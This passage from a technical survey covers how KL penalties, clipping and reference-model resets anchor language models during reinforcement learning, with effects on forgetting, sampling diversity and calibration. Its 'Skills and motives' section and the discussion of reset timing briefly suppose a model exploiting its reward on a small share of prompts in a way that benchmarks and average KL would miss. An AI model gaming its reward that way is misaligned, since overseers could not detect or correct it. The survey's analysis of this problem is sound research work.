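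Yao and colleagues compared the methods in six settings that varied the model and the numerical precision. DRPO matched or exceeded the best accuracy of the other methods in all six. GRPO and SPO often collapsed at low precision. Using no limit sometimes worked well, but accuracy dropped during training in three settings, once from 25% to 17%. A KL penalty towards the sampler consistently did worse than DRPO. Applying DRPO's penalty only to tokens beyond DPPO's limit worked nearly as well as the full method, so the researchers attribute most of the gain to pulling those tokens back.

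The δ of 12.5 reported for the experiments is difficult to reconcile with this explanation. A probability cannot change by more than 1, so with this δ the gradient's multiplier in the published formula would stay between 0.92 and 1.08, and the gradient would never reverse direction. The 12.5 may be a coefficient that the code defines differently from δ in the formula. Otherwise, something other than the described correction must explain the results.

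Yao and colleagues also mention that Kimi k1.5 and K2.5 used a penalty on the squared log-ratio, (ln w)². This penalises distance from the sampler, which may explain why accounts of Kimi's KL penalty conflict.

### How small steps add up

Clipping, masking and DRPO's penalty all measure distance from a policy that changes during training. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) describes some systems that clip around a separate copy of the policy, but they update that copy too. Once the updated policy generates the next batch, the ratios return to about 1, no matter how far the policy has moved from the base model.

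Suppose the base model gives a token a probability of one in a million, and each round of sampling and updating raises the policy's probability by the 20% that standard clipping allows. Each round then adds ln 1.2, or about 0.18 nats, to the log-ratio between the policy and the base model for that token.

| Rounds | Token's probability | Log-ratio to the latest sampler | Log-ratio to the base model |
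|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000012 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.0000062 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 0.009 | 0.18 | 9.1 |
| 72 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 13.1 |

After 72 rounds, the policy produces the token half the time without ever exceeding the limit. By then, a reference penalty in the reward with a β of 0.1 would subtract 1.3 points each time the policy produced this token, more than a correct answer worth 1 point would add. The same penalty measured from the latest sampler would subtract 0.018 points, as it did in the first round.

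A more stable rule can let the model move away from the base model faster. With a δ of 0.15, DPPO would let the same token pass a probability of 0.5 in four rounds. This is deliberate, because Qi and colleagues want rare but useful tokens to gain probability quickly. DPPO's good results on stability are therefore not evidence of stronger anchoring. A run that avoids collapse can also continue for longer, which gives small changes more time to accumulate.

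The table shows how far clipping allows the policy to move, but the policy may move much less in a real run. A hundred equal steps in random directions would typically leave it only ten step lengths from where it started. On-policy training also tends to find solutions near the starting model. A limit on each update cannot explain why the KL stopped rising steadily in Lambert's OLMo 2 run, because such a limit would have allowed the policy to keep moving in the same direction.

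## Why reinforcement learning stays near the base model without a penalty

Reinforcement learning can stay close to its starting model without a KL penalty because it trains on the policy's own samples. A response that the policy never produces earns no reward, so training mostly shifts probability among responses that the policy already sometimes gives. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), by contrast, raises the probability of whatever text the developers supply, however unlikely it was under the model.

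Suppose three methods always solve a problem, and the starting model uses them 30%, 10% and 0.001% of the time. Reinforcement learning will almost certainly settle on the first two. A policy that uses only these, in their original proportions, has a reverse KL from the starting model of ln(1/0.4), or about 0.9 nats. If the demonstrations all use the third method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) pushes the model towards a policy that also solves the problem every time but has a reverse KL of about 11.5 nats.

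### Distance and forgetting

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested whether this difference affects what a model forgets. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with GRPO and with SFT. GRPO used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. For mathematics and chemistry, stronger models wrote the SFT responses. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and evaluated them on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming.

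Scores on the unrelated benchmarks hardly changed with GRPO as accuracy on the new task rose, but they fell with SFT, most sharply after training on mathematics. A robot-control model showed the same pattern.

Shenfeld and colleagues needed hundreds of runs to find out what predicts forgetting, so they switched to a small image classifier. They trained it to recognise clothing and to label a picture of a digit with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measurement explained.

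| Change from the starting model | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
| Internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Size of the weight changes | 0.34 to 0.58 |

Lambert quotes the figure of 0.96 in his lecture without mentioning that it comes from this classifier. For the language models, forward KL had an R² of 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

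Among the label distributions that are always correct, one is closest to the classifier's original predictions. When the classifier was trained by SFT on labels drawn from that distribution, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning. The distribution a model learns therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm.

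Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on the policy's own samples and discourages wrong answers. To separate these two effects, the researchers compared four methods on the chemistry task.

| Training data | Learns from correct answers only | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own samples | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| A fixed dataset | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

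Both on-policy methods reached the same accuracy as the others with a smaller KL, so on-policy data explains the difference in this experiment.

### How close is closest?

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, training with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the successful policy with the lowest reverse KL from the starting model. This policy is the starting model conditioned on success, if the model being trained can represent that distribution.

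The proof treats each update as filtering the current policy's samples and then fitting the policy to what remains. It assumes that the fitting errors add up to a finite total and that the set of possible policies has a certain geometric property. The researchers acknowledge that neural networks generally lack this property.

Ordinary gradient steps don't always meet the condition on fitting errors, even when the policy is very simple. Suppose a policy has a separate adjustable score for each response and starts with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 for two correct responses and 0.6 for a wrong one. Filtering would keep the correct responses at a ratio of 3 to 1. If the policy instead follows the expected gradient in very small steps, the ratio reaches about 24 to 1 by the time the success rate is 99%, so training nearly abandons one of the two solutions. The policy still stays fairly close to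 the base model, with a reverse KL of 1.02 nats, compared with 0.86 for the closest policy with the same success rate.

### Why reverse KL can forget less

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same difference in forgetting with four Llama and Qwen models. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or the Countdown number puzzle, then tested it on the other tasks, along with competition mathematics and two safety datasets. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points, where a negative loss is an improvement.

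| Training task | SFT: gain on task | SFT: average loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on task | GRPO: average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

These GRPO runs used a KL penalty with a coefficient (β) of 0.05. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty, the balance between learning and forgetting stayed about the same, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. The penalty was therefore not the main reason models trained with GRPO forgot less, although it may help in some cases.

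The result seems to conflict with the textbook account of forward KL as mass-covering and reverse KL as mode-seeking. By that account, SFT should forget less than reinforcement learning, because SFT minimises a forward KL from the training data to the policy, while the penalised reinforcement learning objective minimises a reverse KL.

Chen and colleagues explain the conflict with a one-dimensional simulation. The target has two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. They first modeled the policy as a single bell curve over the old peak and trained it until its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9. Its overlap with the old peak fell by 0.64 under forward KL and by 0.70 under reverse KL, which matches the textbook account.

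The next experiment used a policy with two bell curves, one near the old peak and one some distance from the new peak. Training with forward KL, which uses samples from the target, stretched the second curve towards the new peak and took probability from the first, reducing the overlap at the old peak by 0.12. Training with reverse KL uses the policy's own samples. Samples from the first curve already fitted the target, so that curve barely changed while the second moved to the new peak.

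The second case is probably the better analogy for a language model, which has many modes, but the simulation only provides intuition. In the simulation, reverse KL also caused forgetting when the new peak was far enough from the policy's second curve.

### Where the KL explanation falls short

Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between KL and forgetting than Shenfeld and colleagues did. The correlation was 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation. A KL that accompanies serious forgetting after one task may therefore be harmless after another. In one Qwen model, SFT on general knowledge produced a forward KL of 3.0 and lowered scores on other tasks by an average of 14 points. GRPO on Countdown produced a KL of 34.9 in the same model but lowered scores by only 0.9 points.

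The SFT run in this comparison used the model's own correct responses, which are samples from the filtered model. If the training distribution alone determined forgetting, this run should have caused very little. Overfitting may explain why it caused more. SFT keeps raising the probability of the same stored responses, whereas the gradient of the expected reward shrinks as the success rate approaches 100%. Chen and colleagues greatly reduced forgetting by generating new responses at the start of each pass through the data, which fits this explanation.

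*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also reports that output KL does not fully predict forgetting. It compares SFT with reinforcement learning for adapting Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to science questions, and measures damage to the groups of attention heads that supported the model's earlier abilities. SFT learned faster but damaged more of these groups.

### Whether training adds abilities

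If reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model already samples, it may be unable to teach the model much that is new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing RLVR models with their starting models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They measured pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts.

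The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with more attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In a separate run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell steadily.

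Training can raise average accuracy while reducing the number of questions a model can solve in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one question 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. Average accuracy rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts, however, the base model would almost certainly solve both questions and the trained model only one. At a 2% success rate, about 85% of groups of eight responses contain no correct answer, so training rarely reinforces correct answers to the second question. Updates on other questions can still make those answers less likely, because the model uses the same parameters for every question.

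The filtered model would not lose the second question, since filtering raises the success rate on every question the base model can solve. Losses at large k are therefore a sign that training has missed the closest successful policy. When Yue and colleagues added an explicit penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, accuracy with one attempt was similar to training without the penalty, but pass@128 was much lower.

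*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) counted the questions each model gained and lost, with up to thousands of attempts per question.

| Trained model | Solved only after training | Solved only before training |
|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 28 | 56 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 8 | 23 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 16 | 23 |

Sampling noise could easily explain the small net loss in the last row, but not the one in the first row. Most of these models began reinforcement learning from a fine-tuned model, so the comparison does not show how far they are from the pretrained model.

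### Replies to the sharpening view

The strongest objection is that making a practically unreachable response common counts as a gain in ability, even though every response already had some probability before training. Wu and colleagues found that training raised accuracy on a hard graph-colouring task from 12% to 96%, although the base and trained models both solved every question within 2,048 attempts. For someone who needs an answer in one attempt, this is a large gain.

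Pass@k can also give credit for lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues partly addressed this concern by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard grade-school problems. The base model produced at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model to 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain their programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

Some results show gains beyond what the base model was observed to do. The ProRL team argues that longer training adds abilities in areas where the starting model was weak, and Wu and colleagues confirmed an advantage over the base model on three puzzle tasks at the largest number of attempts they tried. In Deng and colleagues' GRPO runs, the trained model also solved a few exam questions that the base model had always failed, though the base model might have solved some of them with more attempts.

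*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Its method finds questions at the edge of the base model's ability, adds guidance from a teacher and then applies reinforcement learning. This is weak evidence against Yue and colleagues because they had already found that training on a stronger model's reasoning expands what a model can solve.

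Wu and colleagues found a similar advantage for SFT when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with each method. On Minerva, the *DAPO* recipe scored 41% with one attempt and SFT scored 36%. With 256 attempts, SFT scored 67%, the base model 63%, and *DAPO* 55%. Training on outside text can teach a model solutions it would rarely sample, but it also risks the greater forgetting that Chen and colleagues measured.

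The recipes these studies tested therefore seem mainly to sharpen the base model's distribution, with some exceptions. The evidence does not establish a fixed limit on what reinforcement learning can do. Yue and colleagues suggest that larger runs, better exploration and multi-turn interaction might produce different results.

### Which weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that training changed only 5% to 30% of parameters across ten models and seven algorithms. The changes were spread across nearly all of the weight matrices. Much of the sparsity comes from rounding, so it is not a good explanation for why the models stay close to their starting points.

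Training often stores weights in bfloat16, a format with only two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring values are about 0.00006 apart, so an update of 0.000001 leaves the stored weight unchanged. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained in a more precise format, performance was the same but the weight updates were no longer sparse.

*The Path Not Taken* (2025) agrees that bfloat16 makes the weight updates look sparser than they are, but argues that it does not cause the underlying pattern. It found that reinforcement learning changed the weights most important to each matrix's dominant directions less often than expected by chance. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) confirms that reinforcement learning changes fewer bfloat16 weights than SFT. It also finds that separate SFT runs move the weights in shared principal directions, while separate reinforcement learning runs do not.

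Reinforcement learning therefore tends to make small weight changes that rounding often erases. Their size is weak evidence of how much the model's behaviour changes, because the size of weight changes predicted forgetting poorly in the image classifier.

### Other prompts and later tasks

In several tests on prompts outside the training set, reinforcement learning changed the model less than SFT did, although a low KL on training prompts does not guarantee a low KL elsewhere. Chen and colleagues measured how often judges preferred their models' chat replies to GPT-4's. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 41.6% before training on Countdown, 42.0% after training with GRPO and 0.0% after training with SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues compared internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. Similarity to the starting model, where 1 means identical, was 0.94 after reinforcement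 learning and 0.56 after SFT.

Later work partly replicates these findings. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost almost none of their ability to follow instructions during further reinforcement learning. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained robot-control models on a series of tasks and found little forgetting with reinforcement learning but a great deal with SFT.

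In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that standard reinforcement learning caused severe forgetting in vision-language models trained on a series of varied reasoning tasks. They point out that the usual KL penalty uses prompts from the current task, whereas forgetting depends on how the model's behaviour changes on earlier tasks. Their alternative, which targets KL on the earlier tasks without replaying old data, consistently reduced forgetting.

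There is less evidence from multi-turn agents. *PivotRL* (2026) cites the finding that on-policy training preserves earlier abilities. It also reports a rise from 13% to 61% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, after a training stage that included its method, but that score measures a skill the training targeted, so it doesn't show what the model retained. *TSRL* (2026), which concerns agents that learn tasks in sequence, warns that an initial SFT stage may cause forgetting that later reinforcement learning cannot fully reverse.

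### Skills and motives

A model can also keep its skills while changing how it uses them. Benchmark scores measure whether answers are correct, so they are little evidence of why the model chose them. Two models could get the same score on a test of general knowledge even if one predicts what a knowledgeable writer would say and the other looks for whatever answer will score well.

Average KL can miss such a change too. Suppose a policy matches its starting model exactly on 99% of prompts. On the other 1%, it always uses an exploit that the starting model would produce once in a million responses. The average reverse KL is only about 0.14 nats, and a benchmark that includes none of those prompts would show no change.

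## Long training runs and moving reference models

A reinforcement-learning run can be long because it makes many updates or because each response contains many tokens or tool calls. Cohen and colleagues showed with their silent teacher how longer episodes affect a fixed KL budget. With more updates, the policy can move further from a fixed reference model, and the growing KL penalty can eventually stop the policy improving. Some developers therefore move the reference model during training. This lets the policy keep improving, but the penalty no longer keeps it close to the model it started from.

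### Why a fixed reference can stall training

A policy stops improving once the penalty's gradient cancels the reward's gradient. In the earlier example, with a base success rate of 10% and a β of 0.5, this happened at a success rate of 45%. A smaller β raises this limit but does not remove it.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that ordinary RLVR runs stall after a few hundred steps because the KL term comes to dominate the loss, and that NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) resets its reference model for this reason. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a separate NVIDIA report, also describes the KL term coming to dominate the loss as training progresses.

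However, their β was only 0.0001, which would allow a success rate very close to 100% at the optimum. A large KL term in the loss also doesn't prove that the penalty outweighs the reward, because GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group, so the reward part of the loss can be close to zero while its gradient is large.

A more plausible cause is that the k3 loss pulls strongly on tokens whose probability under the policy has fallen close to zero, and probabilities have more time to fall that far in a longer run. Resetting the reference model to the current policy returns every probability ratio to 1, which removes this pull.

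### Hard resets

Liu, Diao and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Train with a small penalty towards the current reference.
2. When validation scores fall or stop improving, copy the policy's weights into the reference.
3. Clear the optimiser's state, which includes its running averages of past gradients.
4. Continue training from the same policy.

ProRL starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to write long chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Partly for this reason, ProRL keeps the KL penalty, arguing that the case for dropping it applies mainly to base models that have had no fine-tuning.

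Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours, divided into eight successive runs. When the first run was simply extended, its score on Codeforces programming problems suddenly dropped. Validation scores rose again, with the same training setup, after a hard reset that changed both the reference model and the optimiser's state. Because both changed at once, the experiment does not show which of them mattered.

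Later runs also added data, penalised responses that failed to stop, and changed the number and length of responses. Overall, the model gained 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from formatting, because the starting model often put its answers in the wrong tags.

The number of updates this involved is unclear. The report mentions "hundreds of thousands of steps", but 16,000 GPU-hours on 32 GPUs is 500 hours, which would leave only 18 seconds per step even if there were just 100,000 steps. A "step" may therefore not mean a full round of sampling and training.

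DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training replaced the reference model every 400 steps. Huang, Wu and colleagues report a KL coefficient β of 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) resets the reference late in training, when the model has to reason almost entirely in a new language. Removing the resets and the KL penalty together lowered performance substantially, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

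### How resets compound

Let π₀ be the original model. The first round's optimum is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β). If this optimum becomes the next reference, the second round multiplies it by exp(r/β) again. After m rounds,

π_m ∝ π₀ · exp(m · r/β)

This is also the optimum of a single run from the original model with a coefficient of β/m. The table shows the formula's results for a base success rate of 10% and a β of 0.5.

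| Round | Equivalent β for a single run | Success rate | KL from the latest reference | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 86% | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 98% | 0.09 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 99.7% | 0.01 | 2.28 |

A training log that records KL from the latest reference would show a smaller value at the end of each round, even though the policy was moving further from the original model. The four logged values add up to only 0.87 nats, while the actual KL from the original model is 2.28 nats.

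In this example the distance levels off near 2.30 nats because the policy approaches the original model conditioned on success, whose reward cannot be improved. The resets themselves limit how far the policy moves in each round, but not how far it can eventually move. Suppose a behaviour earns one point more than every alternative. With a β of 0.5, the first round's optimal policy produces it more than half the time only if the original model produces it at least 12% of the time. After 25 rounds, a probability of e⁻⁵⁰ under the original model is enough, as in a single run with a β of 0.02.

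The timing of a reset also matters when the policy has started to exploit its reward. If an exploit appears in one in a million of the original model's responses and grows to half of the policy's, a KL penalty in the reward with a β of 0.1 subtracts 1.3 points for it. If the reference is reset when the exploit has already reached 1%, the penalty at half of responses is only 0.39 points, because the exploit is much more common under the new reference.

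### How far real rounds go

The compounding formula assumes that every round reaches its optimum, which rarely happens in real training. In *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, Song and Zhu (2026) measured how far training fell short by training Qwen3.5-9B on two small agent tasks for eight rounds, with a new reference model for each round. In one task, the agent chose which of eight safety tests to run next. In the other, it moved between twelve checkpoints in a physics problem. There were so few options that Song and Zhu could estimate the probability of each choice by sampling the model repeatedly.

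The forward and reverse KL between two exact optima add up to the difference in their average reward times the difference in 1/β. Song and Zhu used this relation to calculate the β that best described each round. This β was about 3.0 times the ideal value in the first task and 3.5 times in the second, so eight real rounds had about the same effect as 2.6 ideal rounds in the first task and 2.3 in the second.

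With this correction, the tilting formula predicted how each choice's probability had changed since the start, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.89. This supports the idea that rounds compound, although more slowly than in theory. However, a model choosing among a handful of options is much simpler than one writing long responses, and the starting model had already been through Qwen's post-training.

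### Why not just lower β?

Ackermann and colleagues compared resetting the reference model with lowering β on summaries of Reddit posts, using a separate reward model as the judge. No reduction in β matched the results of resetting, even though a series of resets should have the same optimum as a single run with a smaller β. The table shows how often the judge scored each model's summaries above the reference summaries in the dataset.

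| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resetting the reference model was less useful for general chat. It made little difference for the two smaller Qwen models, and the 3B model won a smaller share of comparisons with resets (49.2%) than with a fixed reference (52.8%).

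Ackermann and colleagues explain the summarisation results by what happens late in each round. After the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks and the policy settles in a flatter region, where the reward model is more accurate. The next round starts from this better position. They therefore reset at fixed intervals and train past the point where the reward stops rising. The method needs many more gradient steps than ordinary training, whereas lowering β does not.

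Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. They prove that ordinary policy-gradient training can make the best response exponentially rare while the average reward rises, even if the model initially gives that response at least one time in six. Training then takes an enormous number of steps to recover. The proof uses exact gradients and one parameter per response, so neither sampling noise nor shared parameters cause the failure.

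A penalty towards the original model does not solve this problem. β must be small for the policy to get close to the maximum reward, and a penalty that weak pushes back strongly only after the best response has become extremely rare. With resets, β can stay large. Each round then has a nearby target that is easier to reach, and the improvements add up over the rounds.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that, if the rounds are accurate enough, every policy in the series gives an optimal response at least half as often as the original model does, for most prompts. With ten rounds and an original success rate of 10% on every prompt, each round must end extremely close to its target, within about 0.000005 nats. The full convergence proofs also assume a simplified model whose internal features stay fixed. The theory explains why resets might preserve useful solutions, but it does not show that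 practical runs meet these conditions.

The guarantee also covers only the best responses, so a policy can keep producing them while losing much of the original model's other behaviour. According to Huang, Jiang and colleagues, Kimi's squared-loss method amounts to the same kind of repeated reset, so its regularisation can stabilise training without anchoring the policy to the pretrained model.

### Moving averages

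A reference can also change gradually. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, use an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's weights:

reference weights ← η · reference weights + (1 − η) · policy weights

With η at 0.99, each update moves the reference 1% of the way towards the current policy. Zhang and Ba recommend this value with an update every ten training steps. At that rate, the starting model still makes up 61% of the reference after 500 steps, but less than 1% after 5,000. An EMA reference may therefore act almost like a fixed anchor in a short run but not in a long one.

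Their equations also show how the two kinds of anchor differ. Suppose that the reward pushes the weights by the same amount s at every step, and that the penalty removes a fraction c of the gap between policy and reference. If the reference also updates at every step, the policy settles at a speed of

s · (1 − η) / (1 − η + c)

With a fixed reference, η is 1 and the speed falls to zero. With η at 0.99 and c at 0.01, the policy keeps moving at half its unpenalised speed. This calculation assumes that the gradient and the penalty's strength relative to the gap stay constant, which is only approximately true, and only over short periods.

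Zhang and Ba tested their method on the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model that Liu, Diao and colleagues used. It averaged 52.8% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.3% for ordinary GRPO. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen base model to answer questions with a search engine. Replacing the fixed reference with the EMA raised its average score from 31.2% to 34.8%.

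Calculating the KL exactly over the most likely tokens and sampling from the rest gave a more precise estimate of the penalty and raised the search score further, to 42.3%. The moving reference therefore accounts for about a third of the improvement over GRPO. Zhang and Ba also found that training collapsed without a small positive β when they updated all the model's weights.

Earlier methods used similar ideas. Elastic Reset, from 2023, keeps a moving average of the policy but does not use it as the reference. TR-DPO updates the reference model during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation tests, TR-DPO's win rates stayed within two percentage points of ordinary DPO's, so moving the reference does not help every algorithm.

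### Anchoring to the best checkpoint

Huang, Wu and colleagues designed ARMOR for runs in which the training reward keeps rising but validation scores begin to fall. It uses the checkpoint with the best validation score as the reference model and adds one of that checkpoint's correct responses to each group.

ARMOR has no KL penalty. It changes the importance ratio instead, replacing each policy probability π with the mixture

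α · π + (1 − α) · π_ref

in both the numerator and the denominator. This widens the clipping range for tokens that the reference considers likely. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.01 when sampled and has a probability of 0.1 under the reference. With ordinary clipping at 20%, its limits are 0.008 and 0.012. With α at 0.8, they become 0.003 and 0.017.

With the modified ratio alone, performance rose at first but eventually collapsed. The added responses prevented this collapse, but the final scores were lower without the modified ratio.

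For Qwen3-8B-Base, the *DAPO* baseline reached its best validation score after 70 steps. Another 220 steps with ARMOR raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 28.1% to 34.5%. The gain on AIME 2024 was larger, from 37.0% to 48.1%, but the researchers also used that exam to choose the checkpoints.

Huang, Wu and colleagues then tried replacing ARMOR's reference every 80, 120 or 160 steps. All three schedules produced higher scores than keeping the reference fixed. Starting from a checkpoint whose performance had already declined also worked, but the final score was lower than when training started from the best checkpoint.

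They also tried a KL penalty towards the original base model at this stage, and performance deteriorated rapidly. A good recent checkpoint was evidently a better anchor than the pretrained model for continuing a successful run. However, ARMOR chooses the best checkpoint by its score on the validation exam. The highest-scoring checkpoint could be less calibrated or more prone to exploiting its reward than others, and ARMOR would still train the next policy to stay near it.

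### Measuring distance over a long run

These methods make it harder to tell how far a policy has moved from where it started. Liu, Diao and colleagues plot KL across their eight runs, but they measure it from the current reference, so it returns to zero after every reset. Huang, Wu and colleagues measure KL in both directions from the best checkpoint. Neither measurement gives the distance from the pretrained model.

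Ackermann and colleagues plot KL from the initial model, including for policies trained with resets, but those policies write short summaries and the initial model had already been fine-tuned for the task. Lambert's OLMo 2 run is more relevant because it started from a base model, but it used no KL penalty or resets, so it cannot show the effect of a moving reference.

Even less is known about agent runs. Zhang and Ba report their search agents' accuracy but not how far the agents moved from the base model during training. Song and Zhu compare every round with the initial model, but only for single choices among a few options, so their results provide little evidence about long sequences of tool calls.

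Measuring the policy's distance from the base model would take relatively little compute. Developers could store the base model and use it to score a few hundred of the policy's responses at each checkpoint. They would not need to add a penalty, and resetting the reference model would not affect the measurement.

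## Calibration, diversity and goal-directed behaviour as anchoring weakens

The signs that a trained model still behaves like a predictor do not all change together. For example, reinforcement learning often makes a model overconfident but leaves most of its next-token probabilities almost unchanged.

### Calibration

The best-known comparison of a model's calibration before and after RLHF is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) cites it as evidence that RLHF can make a model miscalibrated by collapsing its output distribution, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) says this happens even when accuracy improves. OpenAI had used a KL penalty for InstructGPT, and if it also used one for GPT-4, the penalty was not enough to preserve calibration.

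Calibration is easy to measure on multiple-choice questions because the answer is a single token. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the test to open questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%.

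In more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without a chain of thought, whatever their size. Many of the post-trained versions were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the base model and a supervised fine-tuned version were fairly well calibrated, but a version further trained with DPO was not. DPO uses a reference model, so the model lost calibration despite having an anchor.

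Nakkiran and colleagues argue that base models are calibrated because next-token training corrects miscalibration that is easy to fix. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but only 60% accurate. It could lower its training loss by giving its most likely answer less probability on those questions, and pretraining should find such an easy improvement. This works only if the model can predict the distribution of its answers from the question alone. They tested this condition by training small adapters to predict a model's distribution of answers. Models that could learn this easily were also better calibrated.

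A pass-or-fail reward makes no such correction. In the earlier example, one answer was right 70% of the time and the only alternative 30%. If a calibrated base model cannot distinguish the questions where the first answer is wrong, the optimal policy under a reverse KL penalty gives that answer a probability of 78% when β is 1, 95% when β is 0.2 and 99.2% when β is 0.1. The answer is still right only 70% of the time. Even complete certainty would put the policy only 0.36 nats from the base model, so the much smaller values of β in many reasoning recipes can do little to prevent overconfidence.

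### Calibration of reasoning models

Chain-of-thought reasoning complicates the comparison because base models are poorly calibrated when they use it. Nakkiran and colleagues found them underconfident on grade-school mathematics, where the most common answer was almost always right but made up a fairly small share of the samples. In such a case, training that makes the samples agree more often could improve calibration.

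Measurements of reasoning models are accordingly mixed. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence on AIME 2024 from about 0.88 to more than 0.98, and a measure of its overconfidence from 0.312 to 0.362. Most of the overconfidence was therefore present before GRPO, in a model that had already been through Qwen's own post-training.

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, on trivia questions. DeepMath-Zero, which was trained only with reinforcement learning, had an error of 0.156, compared with 0.114 for its non-reasoning counterpart. Training only with SFT also made calibration worse, so reinforcement learning is not the only possible cause. Calibration improved in a GLM model trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning, which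 had an error of 0.120, compared with 0.146 for its base model.

*Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that the stated confidence of two models trained with reinforcement learning, DeepCoder-14B and Skywork-32B, was better calibrated than that of their SFT-only counterparts on every reasoning benchmark it used. These comparisons are between whole training stages, so they do not show how calibration depends on the KL coefficient β.

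Developers can also reward calibration directly. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the model states its confidence with each answer, and the reward depends on both. For example, if the reward subtracts the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. This kind of training reduced calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports a method that improved both accuracy and calibration in mathematics and programming.

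These models are calibrated because they were rewarded for calibration, so their stated confidence is not evidence that they still resemble the pretrained model. Good calibration in a base model reflects what it learned from text.

### Entropy and diversity

When researchers measure confidence by agreement among samples, overconfidence and a loss of diversity are the same change. They often measure diversity during training by the entropy of the next-token distribution. A distribution over two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats. If the probabilities become 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy falls to 0.06 nats.

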